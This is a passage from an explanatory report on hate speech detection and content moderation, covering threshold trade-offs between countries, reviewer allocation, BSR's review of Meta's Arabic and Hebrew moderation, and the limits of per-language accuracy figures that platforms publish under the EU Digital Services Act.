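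For example, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 60%, the platform would wrongly flag 1.04% of harmless posts in India and 0.12% in Kenya. The conflict disappears only if hate speech is equally prevalent in both countries, or if the detector makes no false positives or catches no hate speech.

An operator who wants equal precision in both countries would normally have to raise the threshold in the one with less hate speech, which lowers recall there. The hypothetical detector with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 2% had a precision of 38% at India's prevalence and 7% at Kenya's. The table shows what happens to 20,000 Kenyan posts, 40 of them hateful, if the operator raises the Kenyan threshold until precision there is also 38%. Its figures were calculated by treating the scores of hateful and harmless posts as two bell curves of equal width, which is only a rough model of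 a real detector.

| Kenyan threshold | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in India | 28 of 40 | 399 | 7% |
| Raised to match India's precision | 12 of 40 | 20 | 38% |

Raising the threshold prevents about 380 harmless posts from being flagged but lets through 16 more hateful ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the operator is trying to equalize.

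People who worry most about censorship would probably equalise the false positive rate, so that a harmless post is as likely to be removed in India as in Kenya, while people who worry most about abuse would equalise recall, so that the targets of hate speech get the same protection. An operator can do both if the detector ranks posts equally well in the two countries. Precision will then be lower in Kenya, where hate speech is rarer, so a larger share of the posts removed there will be harmless.

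Platforms have their own reasons to prefer equal precision. It makes removals equally easy to defend on appeal and reviewers' time equally productive everywhere. Precision is also the accuracy figure that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes worldwide. Meta first reported it, as "enforcement precision", in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

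Those figures are averages over all countries and policies, so precision in a small country could be much lower than 91% and hardly affect the average.

Human rights law gives some support for judging a threshold by the errors it produces for each group, not only by whether it is the same for everyone. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, notes that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids distinctions by language and national origin. A practice that looks neutral can still discriminate if it disproportionately affects particular groups without an objective justification. Wisniak also cites a warning from the UN human rights office that a model's weaker performance in some languages can be a form of discrimination. This argument counts against a single threshold that works badly for Arabic speakers,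 but it doesn't settle whether the platform owes them equal false positive rates or equal protection from hate speech when it can't give both.

### Where to put the reviewers

Human reviewers can make the conflict matter less. Higher precision reduces wrongful removals in both countries, though India's rate stays 8.6 times Kenya's. Suppose reviewers check every flag before the platform removes anything, and precision rises from 50% to 95% in both countries while recall stays at 60%. Out of every 100,000 harmless posts, wrongful removals would fall from 1,038 to 55 in India and from 120 to 6 in Kenya. The gap between the two countries would shrink from 918 posts to about 50.

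Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) explains that its AI can leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it, or send it to a reviewer. The company ranks posts for review by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. An operator of such a system can set two thresholds in each country, a high one for automatic removal and a lower one for review. Where the detector is weak, it can raise the removal threshold and lower the review threshold, but that only helps if there are enough reviewers to read the extra posts.

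Hate speech is more common in India than in Kenya, so with the same threshold in both countries, a flagged post is much more likely to be hateful in India. A manager who wants each reviewer to find as much hate speech as possible would therefore assign nearly all of them to India. Kenyans would get less protection because hate speech is rarer in their country, which is a poor reason from the victim's point of view.

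Platforms seem to staff by the size of the market. The simulation of Twitter's moderation found that reported staffing would leave Arabic almost unmoderated while German did fairly well. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a report by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati on eight social media platforms in the second half of 2025, shows similar unevenness within the EU. Facebook and Instagram together had 2,961 moderators for Spanish and 1,923 for Portuguese, but three for Estonian, two for Latvian and one for Maltese. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators, and TikTok had cut its number from 27 in 2023 to 11.

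Small languages need fewer reviewers, so unequal numbers are not unfair in themselves. But a single reviewer for Maltese can't cover nights and holidays, and has no colleague to catch mistakes.

### Arabic and Hebrew moderation at Meta

Meta has the clearest public record of a platform dealing with unequal moderation. When violence broke out in Israel, Gaza and the West Bank in May 2021, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, recommended an independent examination of whether the company had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned BSR (2022), a sustainable business network and consultancy, which interviewed Meta's staff and people affected on all sides, and examined internal data and individual cases.

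BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also proactively detected potentially violating content at a much higher rate in Arabic. BSR attributed this largely to Meta's rules on dangerous organisations and its classifiers. The rules incorporate American terrorism law, which affects Palestinians more, partly because Hamas governs Gaza. Meta also had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

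In Hebrew, by contrast, violating posts more often stayed up, mainly because Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. But Meta also removed harmless posts by Israeli users and left up some Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis.

BSR suspected two further causes of the wrongful Arabic removals and asked Meta to investigate them. The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because the dialect is less common and the training data probably reproduced the mistakes of reviewers who didn't understand it well. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect the posts were written in. The second problem would worsen the first, because the next version of the classifier would learn from the wrong labels these reviewers gave.

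Some of the worst errors came from block lists and account penalties rather than thresholds. A contractor's employee added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a block list while copying terms from a US Treasury list that named the Al Aqsa Brigade. Instagram users then couldn't search the hashtag to find posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Meta also penalised accounts for posts it had removed by mistake, and the penalties stayed in place for users who didn't appeal.

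The review provides only limited evidence about hate speech detectors. Most of the errors it describes fell under Meta's rules on dangerous organisations and incitement to violence. BSR published no error rates because it judged Meta's data not good enough for formal disclosure. It also had no figures for how common violating content was in each country, since Meta measured this only for whole markets such as Arabic. The higher number of wrongful removals per Arabic speaker could therefore be due to a higher false positive rate, or partly to more violating posts, since more removals at the same precision would include more mistakes. BSR concluded that Meta's policies and practices had produced unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, but it did not find intentional bias.

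Meta (2022) announced alongside the review that it had launched a Hebrew classifier. Routing posts to moderators by Arabic dialect took longer. Meta (2023) said that an assessment using two years of data supported such routing for the most severe content, and Meta (2024) said that work was continuing. According to Meta (2025), the company launched a system in November 2024 that detects a post's Arabic dialect and prioritises the post for the moderators most likely to understand it.

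Meta seems to have read one of BSR's recommendations narrowly. BSR had asked it to assess whether a dialect-specific Arabic classifier was feasible, and Meta marked this complete in 2023 after deciding to add software that identifies a post's dialect. That helps route posts to reviewers, but it does not improve the hostile speech classifier on Palestinian Arabic. Routing can't make up for this, because posts that the classifier removes automatically or never flags don't reach a reviewer.

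According to the final update, in December 2025, 16 of the 21 recommendations have been fully implemented. Meta dropped the recommendation to track hate speech by the group attacked, citing limited resources. The company says it expects dialect routing to reduce errors but gives no measurements.

Outsiders have not been able to measure the effect either. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh (2023) welcomed the Hebrew classifier and urged Meta to carry out every recommendation. A year later, 12 organisations complained in a joint letter, published as ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine while inflammatory Hebrew speech was "running rampant". They asked for the Hebrew classifier's accuracy, precision and recall. Their letter is dated 30 October 2024, just before Meta launched dialect routing, so it can't show whether the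 routing worked.

### What the EU requires platforms to publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, broken down by the EU's official languages. For Facebook, Meta reports an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automatically removed content that it later restored. The table gives this rate for nine of the 24 languages in the first half of 2025, with the number of reviewers for Facebook and Instagram combined.

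| Language | Automation overturn rate | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 |
| Italian | 23.1% | 343 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 3,045 |
| German | 18.5% | 635 |
| French | 15.7% | 606 |
| English | 10.7% | 310 |
| Polish | 9.7% | 135 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 3 |
| Slovenian | 5.9% | 13 |

The rates differ by a factor of four, and their order is not what one would expect from the amount of training data. They don't establish that Meta's automation works better in Estonian than in Spanish. The overturn rate is closest to the share of removals that are wrong (one minus precision), but it misses every wrongful removal that nobody reversed. If Spanish speakers appeal more often, their rate will be higher even with the same detector. Estonian's rate might also be low because Meta automatically removes only the most blatant posts in that language and misses the rest. Meta calls the rate only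 a "directionally approximate" indicator.

The rate also depends on the denominator. Meta's combined rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%, lower than the Facebook rate for any single language. The combined figure probably includes closures of fake accounts. In those six months Meta automatically closed 105 million Facebook accounts and automatically removed 19 million ordinary posts and other content. Among Facebook removals that users appealed, Meta restored about 35% of the content overall and about 12% of the content it had removed as hateful conduct.

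The error rates by language are almost useless for assessing hate speech detection, because hateful conduct accounted for only 453,083 of the automatic content removals, about 2%. If all of those removals had been wrong, the overall error rate would be only about two points higher than if all had been right.

The rates also omit hate speech that platforms wrongly leave up. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body, certified under the act, that settles disputes between users and platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when it reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech and overturned the platform in 70% of them, according to Euronews (2026). People probably take only their strongest cases that far, so 70% is not an estimate of how often platforms wrongly leave posts up.

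Newer reports are somewhat better. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) describes a common, machine-readable template that platforms first used for the second half of 2025. The template has fields for accuracy, precision and recall in each language. Reporting recall would fill the largest gap, if platforms estimate it from random posts, not only from content they have already flagged.

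The first reports under the template are unreliable, however. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight of the largest social media platforms. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found that Facebook had put 70% of its own moderation decisions in a vague "other" category, and Snapchat 91%. Auditors can't calculate an error rate for hate speech without knowing which decisions concerned it.

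Even perfect figures for each language would not show whether a detector treats two countries differently. Facebook had 32.9 million monthly users in Germany and 4.2 million in Austria. If automatic removals in German were split between the countries in the same proportion, the published rate of 18.5% could mean 18.5% in both, or 16% in Germany and 38% in Austria. Because Germany has far more users, a platform could serve Austrians much worse with little effect on the overall rate for German.

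The gap is wider for most of the populations in HateDay. The language breakdown leaves out Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, which millions of people in the EU speak, because they are not official EU languages. It includes English, but the act covers Facebook's service only in the EU, so the 10.7% figure for English does not cover posts in India, Kenya or Nigeria.
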